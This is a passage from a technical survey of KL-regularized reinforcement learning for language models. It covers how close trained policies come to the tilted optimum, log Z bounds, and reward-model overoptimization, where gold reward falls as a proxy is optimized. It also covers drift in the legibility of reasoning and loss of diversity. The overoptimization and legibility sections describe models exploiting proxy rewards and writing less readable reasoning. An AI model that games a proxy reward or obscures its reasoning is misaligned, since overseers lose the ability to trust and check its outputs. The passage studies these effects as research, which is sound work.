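Zhao and colleagues then used such bounds to measure trained policies. They compared PPO, DPG (which minimizes the forward divergence) and their own contrastive method, which learns twist functions and uses them to adjust the model's next-token probabilities. Each cell gives the reverse and then the forward divergence from the target, in nats:

| Task | Tokens written | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twists |
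|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories (TinyStories-33M) | 20 | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star reviews (GPT-2 Medium) | 10 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Infilling before 10 given tokens (TinyStories-33M) | 15 | 19.37 / 14.07 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Infilling before 1 given token (TinyStories-33M) | 2 | 0.52 / 1.09 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.25 |

In the first two tasks, the target multiplies the model's probability for each text by the classifier's probability that the text is toxic or a one-star review. The estimate of log Z was the midpoint between bounds with K = 500. The remaining averages were estimated from 2,000 samples of each policy and 2,000 exact samples of the target. Their sampling error was mostly 0.05 to 0.10 nats, and 0.2 to 0.3 nats for the longer infilling task.

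On the stories, each method did best on the divergence it was minimizing. PPO had the lowest reverse divergence, but it gave too little probability to some texts that the target favors, which raised its forward divergence. The methods differ here mainly in the kind of error they make, since the sums of the two divergences, which do not depend on log Z, are almost the same: 2.30 for PPO, 2.21 for DPG and 2.18 for contrastive twists.

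On the other tasks, DPG was closer to the target than PPO in both directions. PPO was also much less consistent on the reviews, where its reverse divergence had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.31 over five training runs, compared with ±0.04 for DPG. On infilling, DPG trained on exact samples from the target, whereas PPO had only its own samples, so that comparison tests the training data as much as the two divergences. The reverse divergences on infilling are also large because a passage that does not fit the continuation makes the continuation extremely improbable, and one such passage can add dozens of nats to the average.

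Some of the remaining distance comes from stopping early. In a separate comparison on the stories, DPG was 2.35 and 2.48 nats from the target at an earlier point in training, compared with 1.09 and 1.12 in the main results. Training on exact samples instead of approximate ones reduced the earlier distances to 1.51 and 1.50. The model class may also contribute, because for the reviews the researchers froze GPT-2 Medium and trained only a three-layer network on top of it. They also gave every method the same number of samples and did not tune how many gradient steps PPO took on each batch, so a better-tuned PPO might have come closer.

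### The untrained model's own distance

A remaining distance of one nat is only informative next to the distance before training. Setting π = π_ref in the two formulas gives

KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = log Z − E_ref[r]/β and KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z.

Khalaf and colleagues derive the second of these for reward percentiles. In the running example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 increases the untrained reference policy's reverse distance from 0.284 to 13.7 nats and its forward distance from 0.335 to 2.3 nats. As β falls, the reverse distance keeps growing because the reference policy still produces low-reward responses that π* almost rules out. The forward distance levels off at −log of the reference probability of the best responses. The same reverse distance remaining after training can therefore be a large failure at one β and a small one at another.

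If one in 100,000 of the untrained model's stories exceeded 99% toxicity, the model would be 11.5 nats in the forward direction from the target restricted to such stories. For the classifier-weighted stories and reviews, the untrained model's forward distance from the target is at most −log Z, where Z is the average probability the classifier gives to the model's texts. If that average were 1%, the limit would be 4.6 nats. Judging from these figures, training seems to have covered much of the distance, but the exact fraction can't be calculated from them.

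Infilling looks less successful. The untrained model's forward distance, averaged over continuations, is the mutual information between the passage and the continuation. This mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the ten given tokens. If that entropy is 14 nats or less, PPO's forward distance of 14.07 is no improvement on the untrained model.

A rough lower limit on the forward distance requires only the reward's variance σ² under the reference policy and its range R. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that

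KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ (σ²/R²) · (1 − e^(−R/β) · (1 + R/β)).

For a 0/1 reward with a 20% success rate and β = 0.1, the limit guarantees a distance of at least 0.16 nats, while the true distance is 1.61 nats. The limit is too weak to show that a target is close, though it can show that one is far away.

### Importance weights and the slope of the log-ratio

Two other checks need less computation and avoid estimating log Z. The first uses the trained policy as the proposal distribution. All importance weights equal Z when π = π*, so a wide spread in the weights proves that the policy has not reached the optimum. The second plots log-ratios against rewards for several responses to the same prompt. At the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β.

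The slope test can also show how a policy differs from π*. GRPO's standardized rewards would produce a different slope for each prompt. A forward KL penalty would make the line curve. In the running example at β = 1, the log-ratios of the optimum under that penalty rise by 0.61 from the first response to the second and by 1.81 from the second to the third, while those of π* rise by 1 each time.

A policy can pass either test on its own samples and still be far from the optimum, though. The policy (0.49, 0, 0.51), which never gives the second response, has nearly equal weights of 1.43 and 1.45 on the other two and a slope of 0.99, but its shortfall is larger than the untrained policy's. Its average weight gives an estimate of 0.364 for log Z, and the true value is 0.684. Sampling from the reference policy would expose the problem, because about one in five responses would be the second one,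 where the log-ratio is minus infinity.

In a related check, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, plotted the implicit reward of Llama models with 8 billion parameters against response length. The actual reward came from a model trained to counteract a preference for longer answers. The implicit reward still rose with length for DPO, which used the actual reward only through preference labels. It rose little, if at all, for REBEL and their own method, QRPO, which both fit log-ratios to the reward values. A length trend in the implicit reward that is absent from the actual reward is evidence that a policy has missed π*, but the absence of such a trend does not show that the slope is right.

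### Rejection sampling as a measurement

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) presents a sampler that also estimates how far its output is from the target. Exact rejection sampling needs an upper bound on the importance weights. The paper's method, quasi-rejection sampling, uses any positive number c in place of that bound and accepts a draw of weight w with probability min(1, w/c). The main theorem shows that the total variation distance between the accepted samples and the target is at most the target's probability of responses whose weight exceeds c. Raising c reduces the error but rejects more draws.

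In the running example at β = 1, with the reference policy as the proposal, a cap of e has the same effect as the reward ceiling of 1 in the earlier rejection-sampling example. The sampler accepts 56% of draws. The total variation distance between its output distribution and π* is 0.193, below the theorem's bound of 0.373. Exact sampling requires a cap of e², at which the sampler accepts only 27% of draws.

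When a trained policy is the proposal, the trade-off between error and acceptance rate measures how useful the policy is as a substitute for the target. If the policy equals π*, every draw can be accepted with no error. Eikema and colleagues compared the untrained model, several prompts and a DPG-trained model as proposals for GPT-2 small on texts containing "Wikileaks". If a proposal never gives some responses, the error is at least the target's total probability of those responses, whatever the cap. The error is also estimated from the proposal's samples, so the estimate can miss a response that the policy now almost never gives.

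### Exact answers in small problems

When researchers can list every response, they need no bounds. Dandapanthula and colleagues used spaces of 32, 128 and 512 possible outputs to check whether training reaches the tilted distribution that their labeling method samples from. For each value of β, they trained 486 policies for 2,048 updates and counted how many came within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the exact target:

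| β | Adam, exact gradient | Adam, sampled gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 486 | 486 | 486 |
| 0.5 | 486 | 459 | 486 |
| 0.17 | 270 | 81 | 486 |

The natural gradient met the tolerance within 128 updates every time, as the theory for tabular policies suggests. Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, had trouble only when regularization was weak, and sampling noise made the problem much worse. The researchers fixed the step sizes in advance, so other settings might do better. Limited model capacity and a wrong fixed point cannot explain Adam's failures, because the natural gradient reached the same targets.

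The optimum can also be computed exactly for long responses if the reference model is simple enough. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider a reference policy in which each token depends only on the previous one, with a reward that is a sum over neighboring pairs of tokens. Multiplying each transition probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for that pair of tokens, gives a matrix, and repeated multiplication by this matrix gives Z. For 100 possible tokens and 500 steps, this takes about 5 million multiplications instead of a sum over 100^500 responses. Researchers could use such a model to test whether an algorithm still finds π* when responses are long, though its soft values are much easier to represent than those of ordinary text.

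### Longer responses and larger models

Zhao and colleagues computed two-sided bounds for responses of 2 to 20 tokens, using models of 33 million and about 355 million parameters, at β = 1. They also sampled a story of up to 200 tokens at β = 0.1, but had no upper bound on its log Z because they lacked exact samples. The earlier DPG experiments on GPT-2 used smaller values of β, including the limit of zero, but relied on importance sampling alone to estimate the distances.

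Long responses loosen the bounds because small errors at each token add up. With K draws from q, the upper bound exceeds log Z by at least

KL(π* ‖ q) − log K,

since the exact sample alone contributes its weight divided by K to the average. DPG's forward distance of 1.12 nats over 20 story tokens is about 0.056 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token response would have a distance of 56 nats, and closing the gap would take at least about e^56 ≈ 2 × 10^24 draws. Sequential Monte Carlo can need far fewer, but only with accurate twist functions. These have to approximate the soft values, which are also what makes π* hard to learn in the first place.

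A smaller β moves the target further into responses that are rare under the reference policy, so exact samples take more computation. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z from reference samples takes about 10^40 draws. In this case the average reward under π* is ten standard deviations above the reference policy's average. A learned Z does not solve this problem, because a network's estimate can be too high or too low and is therefore not a bound. Kim and colleagues train such an estimate with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it is useful for choosing problems.

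Z is much easier to find for some rewards. QRPO trains on reward percentiles, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the rewards are continuous, so

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt, whatever the model's size or the response's length. The untrained model's distances also follow directly. They are 2.7 nats in reverse and 1.3 forward at β = 0.1, and 161 and 4.8 nats at β = 0.003, the weakest regularization for which Matrenok and colleagues report results. To find a trained model's reverse distance, we would need only its average percentile and its KL divergence from the reference.

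Their experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models provide one indirect sign that training misses the optimum. They prove that, for a small enough β, many increasing transformations of the percentile lead to the same optimal policy, but in preliminary runs a logarithmic transformation did slightly worse. They attribute such differences to the difficulty of reaching the optimum, which makes the result depend on how training proceeds.

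Verifiable rewards are even simpler. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a reference success rate of p₀,

Z = 1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^(1/β),

so a good estimate of p₀ is enough, however long the responses are. Suppose that p₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and that the trained policy succeeds 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference. Its reverse distance from π* is then 4 − 9 + 8.39 = 3.39 nats. Only 0.54 nats of this comes from having the wrong success rate. The other 2.85 come from changes in the relative odds of responses with equal reward, which π* would leave alone.

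The same calculation could measure a large reasoning model's distance to the target if its reference stayed fixed during training. The estimate would still be uncertain on hard problems. If none of 1,000 reference samples is correct, the reference's success rate p₀ could plausibly be anything up to about 0.003, so at β = 0.1, log Z could be anywhere from 0 to 4.2.

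## Early stopping and implicit regularization in larger training runs

Measuring how far a large model is from the tilted distribution π* requires a good estimate of log Z, but even without one we can check whether the model behaves as π* would. The formula for π* determines how much reward a policy can earn at a given KL divergence from the reference, how policies trained with different values of β relate to one another, and how often a behavior should occur after training. Several experiments provide evidence about these predictions, although most were designed for other purposes.

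### Reward against KL

No policy earns more expected reward than a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt with coefficient β raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The largest possible gain is therefore σ · √(2 · KL), which is linear in √KL.

A policy below this line has changed in ways that don't increase its expected reward. Its reverse KL divergence from the nearest tilted distribution equals its KL from the reference model minus the KL of the tilt with the same expected reward. A policy with half the reward gain possible at its KL could have reached the same reward with a quarter of that KL, so the other three quarters is its divergence from the nearest tilt.

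In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves for GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimized the proxy reward with PPO or best-of-n sampling. The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, as it would for exact tilts with normally distributed rewards. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

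PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, which is evidence that its policies were not close to any tilted distribution. A tilt never needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same expected reward, so a PPO policy's extra KL is a lower bound on its distance from every tilt. For example, best-of-1,000 has a KL of at most 5.9 nats, so a PPO policy that needed 20 nats to reach the same proxy reward would be at least 14 nats from the nearest tilt.

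Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, so the penalty brought the policy closer to a tilt. But the gold reward at a given KL did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on the training settings.

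The gold reward under PPO followed d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL and a and b are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

The proxy reward defines the training target, so a falling gold reward does not show that training missed it. Best-of-n sampling, whose output distribution is often close to a tilt, produced the same rise and fall in gold reward.

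### When a stopped run is a tilted distribution

In one ideal case, choosing when to stop training is equivalent to choosing the KL penalty coefficient β. If the natural policy gradient starts at the reference policy and maximizes reward without a penalty, t steps of size α give exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/(αt).

Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. In the running example, suppose we follow the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps and stop when the expected reward matches that of the optimum for β = 1:

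| Policy | Probabilities | Log-ratio, second minus first | Log-ratio, third minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for β = 1 | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stopped gradient ascent | (0.303, 0.374, 0.323) | 1.46 | 0.55 |

Because the rewards are evenly spaced, every tilt has evenly spaced log-ratios. The stopped policy's log-ratios are unevenly spaced, so it is not the optimum for any β. But it is only 0.023 nats from the nearest tilt, so early stopping can be a good substitute for the penalty in an easy problem.

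In the coverage-collapse problem of Huang and colleagues, a run that stops on the training plateau can end at a policy far from the KL-regularized optimum, whatever the value of β. That optimum always gives the best response at least half as much probability as the second-best, but on the plateau the best response is exponentially rare.

The comparison by Gao and colleagues also shows that two runs can match in gold reward and KL but have different policies. Their runs with and without the KL penalty matched on both measures but had different proxy rewards, so their policies differed.

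### Predicting models trained with another β

Exact optima for different values of β determine one another. Multiplying the log-ratios of the optimum for β by λ gives the log-ratios of the optimum for β/λ, up to a constant, so

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_β(y)^λ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this formula to imitate a model trained with a different β, without retraining. The formula gives the reference policy at λ = 0, the trained policy at λ = 1, and the policy for half the original β at λ = 2.

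Sampling from this mixture of whole responses is as hard as sampling from π*, so their method, DeRa, mixes the next-token distributions instead. At each position, it adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits and samples a token from the result. This ignores how each token choice affects the normalizing constants at later positions. In the two-token version of the running example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 this way gives (0.113, 0.189, 0.698), while the exact optimum is (0.092, 0.193, 0.715). The error is only 0.003 nats here, but it could build up over a long response.

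Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models that they retrained at each regularization strength. In a test with a known reward, they used PPO at β = 0.1 to train T5-small, a small Google model, on news summarization. A summary lost a point if its length was outside a fixed range. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths.

A second test used a larger model, T5-Large, to summarize Reddit posts, with a learned reward model and an initial KL coefficient β of 0.1. DeRa covered values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and another language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even when β was well below 0.1.

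This agreement supports the predicted relation between policies, but the test compares win rates and lengths, not probabilities. It also can't detect an error that all the runs share. If every run had in effect maximized the same distorted reward, the resulting policies would all be tilts towards that reward, and interpolation would predict each of them perfectly. The same would be true if every run had ended at twice its intended coefficient.

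The length reward allows a stricter test because it takes only two values, one point apart. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the odds of a correct length should be e^10 (about 22,000) times the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy met the length requirement 10% of the time, π* would meet it 99.96% of the time. Comparing this rate with the trained model's rate would test the size of the tilt, which interpolation alone does not test.

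Large values of λ amplify errors in the log-ratios. In a task where a PaLM 2 model rewrote lists of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. The reward model may score copying highly. The stray characters could have the same cause, but they could also come from small training errors. An error of 0.5 nats in one token's log-ratio becomes 2.5 nats at λ = 5, which makes that token about 12 times too likely relative to a token with no error.

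### Staying close without a penalty

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, yet their policies may still stay near the reference. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that training on a model's own samples favors solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, either by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty or by supervised fine-tuning, and repeated the training with dozens of settings. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more.

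The forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the new task predicted this forgetting. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification task where Shenfeld and colleagues could train to full convergence. On the image task, changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%.

To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a method that trained only on the current policy's correct answers both moved less in KL than two methods that used fixed data. One of the fixed-data methods also learned from incorrect answers, so negative examples alone did not keep a policy close. The result for the two methods that sampled from the current policy fits the theory, because both have the same expected gradient before GRPO's rescaling. Subtracting the mean reward changes only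 the noise in the gradient.

They also give a theorem that policy gradients with a 0/1 reward converge to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, where training starts. If the policy class is unrestricted, this is the reference policy conditioned on success, which is also the limit of π* as β goes to zero. However, the argument analyzes a procedure that alternates between two exact projections, first onto the successful policies and then back onto the policy class, and ordinary gradient steps don't carry out these projections.

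Suppose a reference policy gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and an incorrect one 0.7. As in the coverage collapse, exact gradient ascent in small steps increases the ratio of the more likely correct response to the less likely one, from 2:1 to about 5:1 at a 90% success rate and 14:1 at 99%. With further training, the ratio grows without limit. At 99% success, the policy's KL from the reference is 1.35 nats, although 1.14 would have been enough for that success rate. The natural policy gradient would have kept the ratio at 2:1.

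An experiment in *RL's Razor* supports the same conclusion. In the image task, the network was shown a digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution with the smallest KL from the original network and trained a network on it. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning solution was closer to the original network than typical supervised solutions, but apparently not at the minimum that the theorem describes.

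How close the language models came is something the same kind of data could show. If a policy's success rate on a problem rises from p₀ to p, its reverse KL must be at least

p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Any KL above this minimum is the policy's distance from the nearest tilt. A small total KL is encouraging because it limits that distance, but how much of the total is excess depends on how much the success rate has improved.

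Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights, which has been suggested as another sign of implicit regularization. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, because many updates were too small to change the stored value. When they trained in a more precise format, the models performed equally well and the updates were not sparse. Sparse updates are therefore weak evidence about how the policy's distribution has moved.

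### Changes that the reward does not require

A reward for correct final answers does not constrain the wording of the reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far this wording can drift from human language, measuring drift as the forward divergence from the distribution of human text to the model. They prove that drift has no upper limit if the only requirement is that expected reward never falls, but has a finite limit in supervised training if the loss on a fixed data distribution never rises.

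The theorem covers every possible sequence of policies with non-decreasing reward, so it does not conflict with evidence that actual training tends to produce nearby policies. Its measure of drift is also very sensitive to responses that a model stops giving. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, β = 0.1, and the policy drops an incorrect response that had a probability of 1%. This raises the reward by about 0.002 and increases the KL penalty by about 0.001, so even the regularized objective J improves. If humans ever write that response, the measured drift becomes infinite, even though the model's remaining responses are no stranger than before.

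With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum π* can drift from human text by at most 1/β nats more than the reference policy does. It also preserves the reference policy's relative odds among correct responses to the same prompt. Unusual wording should therefore become more common only to the extent that it correlates with correct answers in the reference policy's samples.

A further theorem shows that every limit on drift also limits the achievable reward, though the loss in reward can be tiny. If humans and the reference policy have the same distribution and succeed 30% of the time, a tilt can reach 99.9% success with a drift of 4.2 nats, without changing how correct solutions read. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they do not establish how steep the trade-off is in practice, and they have not tested this theorem experimentally.

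Their experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on school mathematics problems. They used DAPO and repeated each run with five random seeds. Three other language models read growing portions of each solution, without the problem, and guessed the answer that the trained model would give. The legibility score below is the area between the two methods' curves, and a negative value means that reinforcement learning produced less legible solutions:

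| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with equal accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it lost the reward because it kept writing new questions after its first answer. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. They conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior rather than just bring out what it can already do.

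The size of the required tilt does not explain this pattern. If each model had the same success rate on every problem, the minimum KL for these gains would be about 0.38 nats for Llama, 0.19 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen. Qwen required the largest shift, yet its solutions remained the most legible relative to supervised training. The loss of legibility in the other two is therefore more likely to come from the training process than from the target. The evidence covers only small models and one dataset, and legibility measures divergence only indirectly.

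Answer formats provide a more direct test. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes runs where the automatic check accepted the last number if it found no boxed answer, so correct answers earned the same correctness reward with or without a box. Some models still stopped using boxes. In two of three Qwen3-4B runs with an added length reward, accuracy ended at 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict check that required a box, but stayed high under the lenient check.

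The ratio of strict to lenient accuracy is the share of correct answers that are in a box. If the reward depends only on correctness, π* keeps this share the same as in the reference policy on every prompt. The length reward could have favored answers without a box in those two runs, but the same drift occurred in runs that rewarded only the outcome. In those runs, training changed the relative odds of correct answers with and without a box, even though both earned the same reward. When the researchers retrained drifting configurations with the strict check, the drift disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

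### How often a trait should appear

The same reasoning applies to any trait that we can score in a response, such as politeness or agreement with the user. Let T(y) be the score and s = 1/β the strength of the tilt. Differentiating the formula for π* gives

d E[T]/ds = Cov(T, r),

where the average and the covariance are over responses from the current tilt. A trait becomes more common while it goes together with above-average reward, whether or not it causes that reward.

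In the running example, the second response can serve as the trait. At the reference policy its covariance with reward is 0.12, so it becomes more common. By β = 1 the average reward has passed 1, the covariance is slightly negative, and the trait begins to decline. Its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.274, then falls to 0.193 at β = 0.5. Gold reward is also a trait in this sense, so it starts to fall along the exact path once its covariance with the proxy becomes negative.

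Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general rule. If an update multiplies each response's probability by ω(y), the trait's average changes by Cov(ω, T), provided each response's trait score T(y) stays fixed. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. They tested the rule with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each prompt suggested a right or wrong answer. The reward depended only on correctness. Over 100 GRPO-style updates, the covariances closely tracked the measured change in how easily a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

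The Price equation holds for every update, including one that moves away from π*, so this success is not evidence that training reached the optimum. To test for exact tilting, we would need to replace ω with the reweighting implied by the reward alone. Under exact tilting, a small increase Δs in the strength of the tilt should change the trait's mean by Δs · Cov(r, T). Any difference between this prediction and the measured change would come from the algorithm, sampling noise or the model's shared weights.

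Shared weights matter especially in the arithmetic task. When a prompt contains a wrong suggestion, following the suggestion always earns zero reward, so π* follows it less often than the reference policy does. This is true even if 90% of the suggestions in the training data are right, because the tilt acts on each prompt separately. If a model learns from such data to follow suggestions more often, including wrong ones, it has moved away from π* on the prompts with wrong suggestions.

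*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, introduces a related framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, with the aim of finding the causes of misaligned behavior. The paper reports empirical support across several training pipelines and models. Under exact tilting, the only pressure on a trait for a given prompt would be its covariance with the reward, so evidence of any other pressure would also be evidence that training had departed from the path of exact optima.

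### Comparison with a sharpened reference policy

Some researchers argue that training with verifiable rewards mostly sharpens what the original model already does. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Yue and colleagues (2025) to this effect. A natural comparison is the power distribution, which raises each response's reference probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales:

p_α(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α.

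Sampling from the sharpened distribution, which is proportional to π_ref(y)^α, requires no reward. This is a tilted distribution with log π_ref(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). In the running example, α = 2 gives (0.907, 0.074, 0.019) and lowers the expected reward from 0.400 to 0.111, because the most likely response is the worst one. Sharpening can have the same effect as reinforcement learning only where the reference policy already tends to give good responses higher probability.

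Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens one token at a time, so it is not the same operation. Squaring and rescaling the next-token probabilities in the two-token version of the example gives (0.845, 0.124, 0.031). This leaves too much probability on token B, whose probability is split between two continuations. DeRa's token-level mixture also does not account for later tokens.

A trained model could resemble the power distribution without having reached π*. With a 0/1 reward, π* keeps the original relative odds of correct responses, while a power distribution shifts them towards the more likely one. In the example with two correct responses, unpenalized gradient ascent had shifted the odds from 2:1 to 14:1 at 99% success. Raising the original probabilities to a power of about 3.8 would give the same ratio.

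To separate the two effects, we can extend the earlier slope test by regressing the log-ratios on both the reward and log π_ref(y), using samples from the reference policy. The coefficient on log π_ref(y) is zero at π*. For a power distribution, that coefficient is α − 1 and the coefficient on the reward is zero. If both coefficients are clearly positive, the model has learned from the reward but has also sharpened the reference policy in a way that exactly optimizing the KL-regularized objective would not.

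## Is the loss of diversity in the target or in the training?

Language models often give less varied responses after reinforcement learning. This is a failure of training only if the optimum is more varied than the trained policy.

In their 2022 paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues argued that maximizing reward without a KL penalty leads to distribution collapse, because the optimal policy is a point mass that gives the highest-reward response every time. (If several responses share the highest reward, any division of probability among them is optimal.) Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even a small difference in reward can cause this collapse. If 51% of labelers prefer one answer to another, an accurate reward model scores the first about 0.04 higher, and a policy that maximizes this reward alone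 never gives the second.

With a KL penalty, the optimum π* gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, but some of these probabilities may be too small for the responses ever to appear.

### How concentrated the optimum is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses a and b at the optimum. The partition function cancels from their ratio, which leaves

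log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

If the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely as the other in the target. At β = 0.1, the same difference makes it only 2.7 times as likely. With graded rewards and a small β, the target itself can therefore have little diversity.

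In the target, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct answer a thousand times less often than another, that answer stays a thousand times less likely, however weak the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a collapsed target too, because one answer dominates. But the correct answers were just as unevenly distributed in the reference policy before training.

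When the better response is also the rarer one, β determines which of the two is more likely. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability. In one test, two responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the switch should occur at β ≈ 0.132. In the trained policies, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

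The optimum can also be more diverse than the reference policy, as the running example with three responses shows:

| Policy | Probabilities | Chance that two samples match | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | (0.092, 0.193, 0.715) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | (0.00000001, 0.0001, 0.9999) | 0.9998 | 0.001 |

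At β = 1, the tilt takes probability from a dominant bad response and spreads it over better ones, so the optimum is more diverse than the reference policy. A policy that lost diversity in training at that β would have moved away from the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimum is less diverse than the reference policy, so losing diversity would have moved the policy towards it.

### Why "mode-seeking" is a poor explanation

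Many researchers attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. They describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it favors a policy concentrated on one peak of the target, and forward KL as mass-covering.

The standard illustration uses a target with two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and 3. Suppose we approximate it with a single normal distribution. The reverse divergence is smallest when the approximation covers only one peak. The forward divergence is smallest for a wide distribution centered at 0, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, which covers both peaks and the gap between them.

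Both results depend on restricting the policy to one normal distribution. If the policy class contains the target, minimizing either divergence leads to it. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a policy that could set each outcome's probability separately, and the policy recovered both peaks.

The explanation also treats two different divergences as one. Maximizing J minimizes the reverse divergence from the policy to π*, while the penalty inside J measures the divergence from the policy to the reference. Replacing the penalty with a forward divergence changes the optimum, but training still does not minimize a forward KL, because the gradient of the new objective does not match that of a forward divergence to any fixed target.

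A transformer cannot represent every distribution, so some genuine mode-seeking may remain. Reverse KL also makes a policy slow to recover rare responses, as in the coverage collapse. But both effects keep a policy from reaching the target, so they cannot explain why a target would be concentrated.

### Changing the target through the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for good responses. Among the good responses in a batch, the method picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z. Every good response y then gets the reward

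r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and all other responses keep their original reward. At the new optimum, the correction cancels the reference probabilities, so all good responses are equally likely.

In the running example at β = 1 with a threshold of 1, the second response is the anchor. The third response's reward falls from 2 to 1.69, and the optimum becomes (0.392, 0.304, 0.304). This policy has a shortfall of only 0.010 on the original objective. So MARA can remove differences in probability between good responses with only a small shortfall, though here it does so by lowering the reward of the best one.

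They first tested MARA on a task where Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and earned the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty and β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and were just as accurate. MARA changes the rewards very little at these settings. If the reference model gave 1 nine times as often as 2, MARA would raise the reward for 2 by only 0.0022 at β = 0.001.

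This experiment also reveals a training error. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favored, but not all did. A tilted distribution keeps the reference model's preference between equally rewarded answers, and a run that settled on 2 reversed it.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that subtracts the mean reward of the other samples, and MARA was added to a method of this type:

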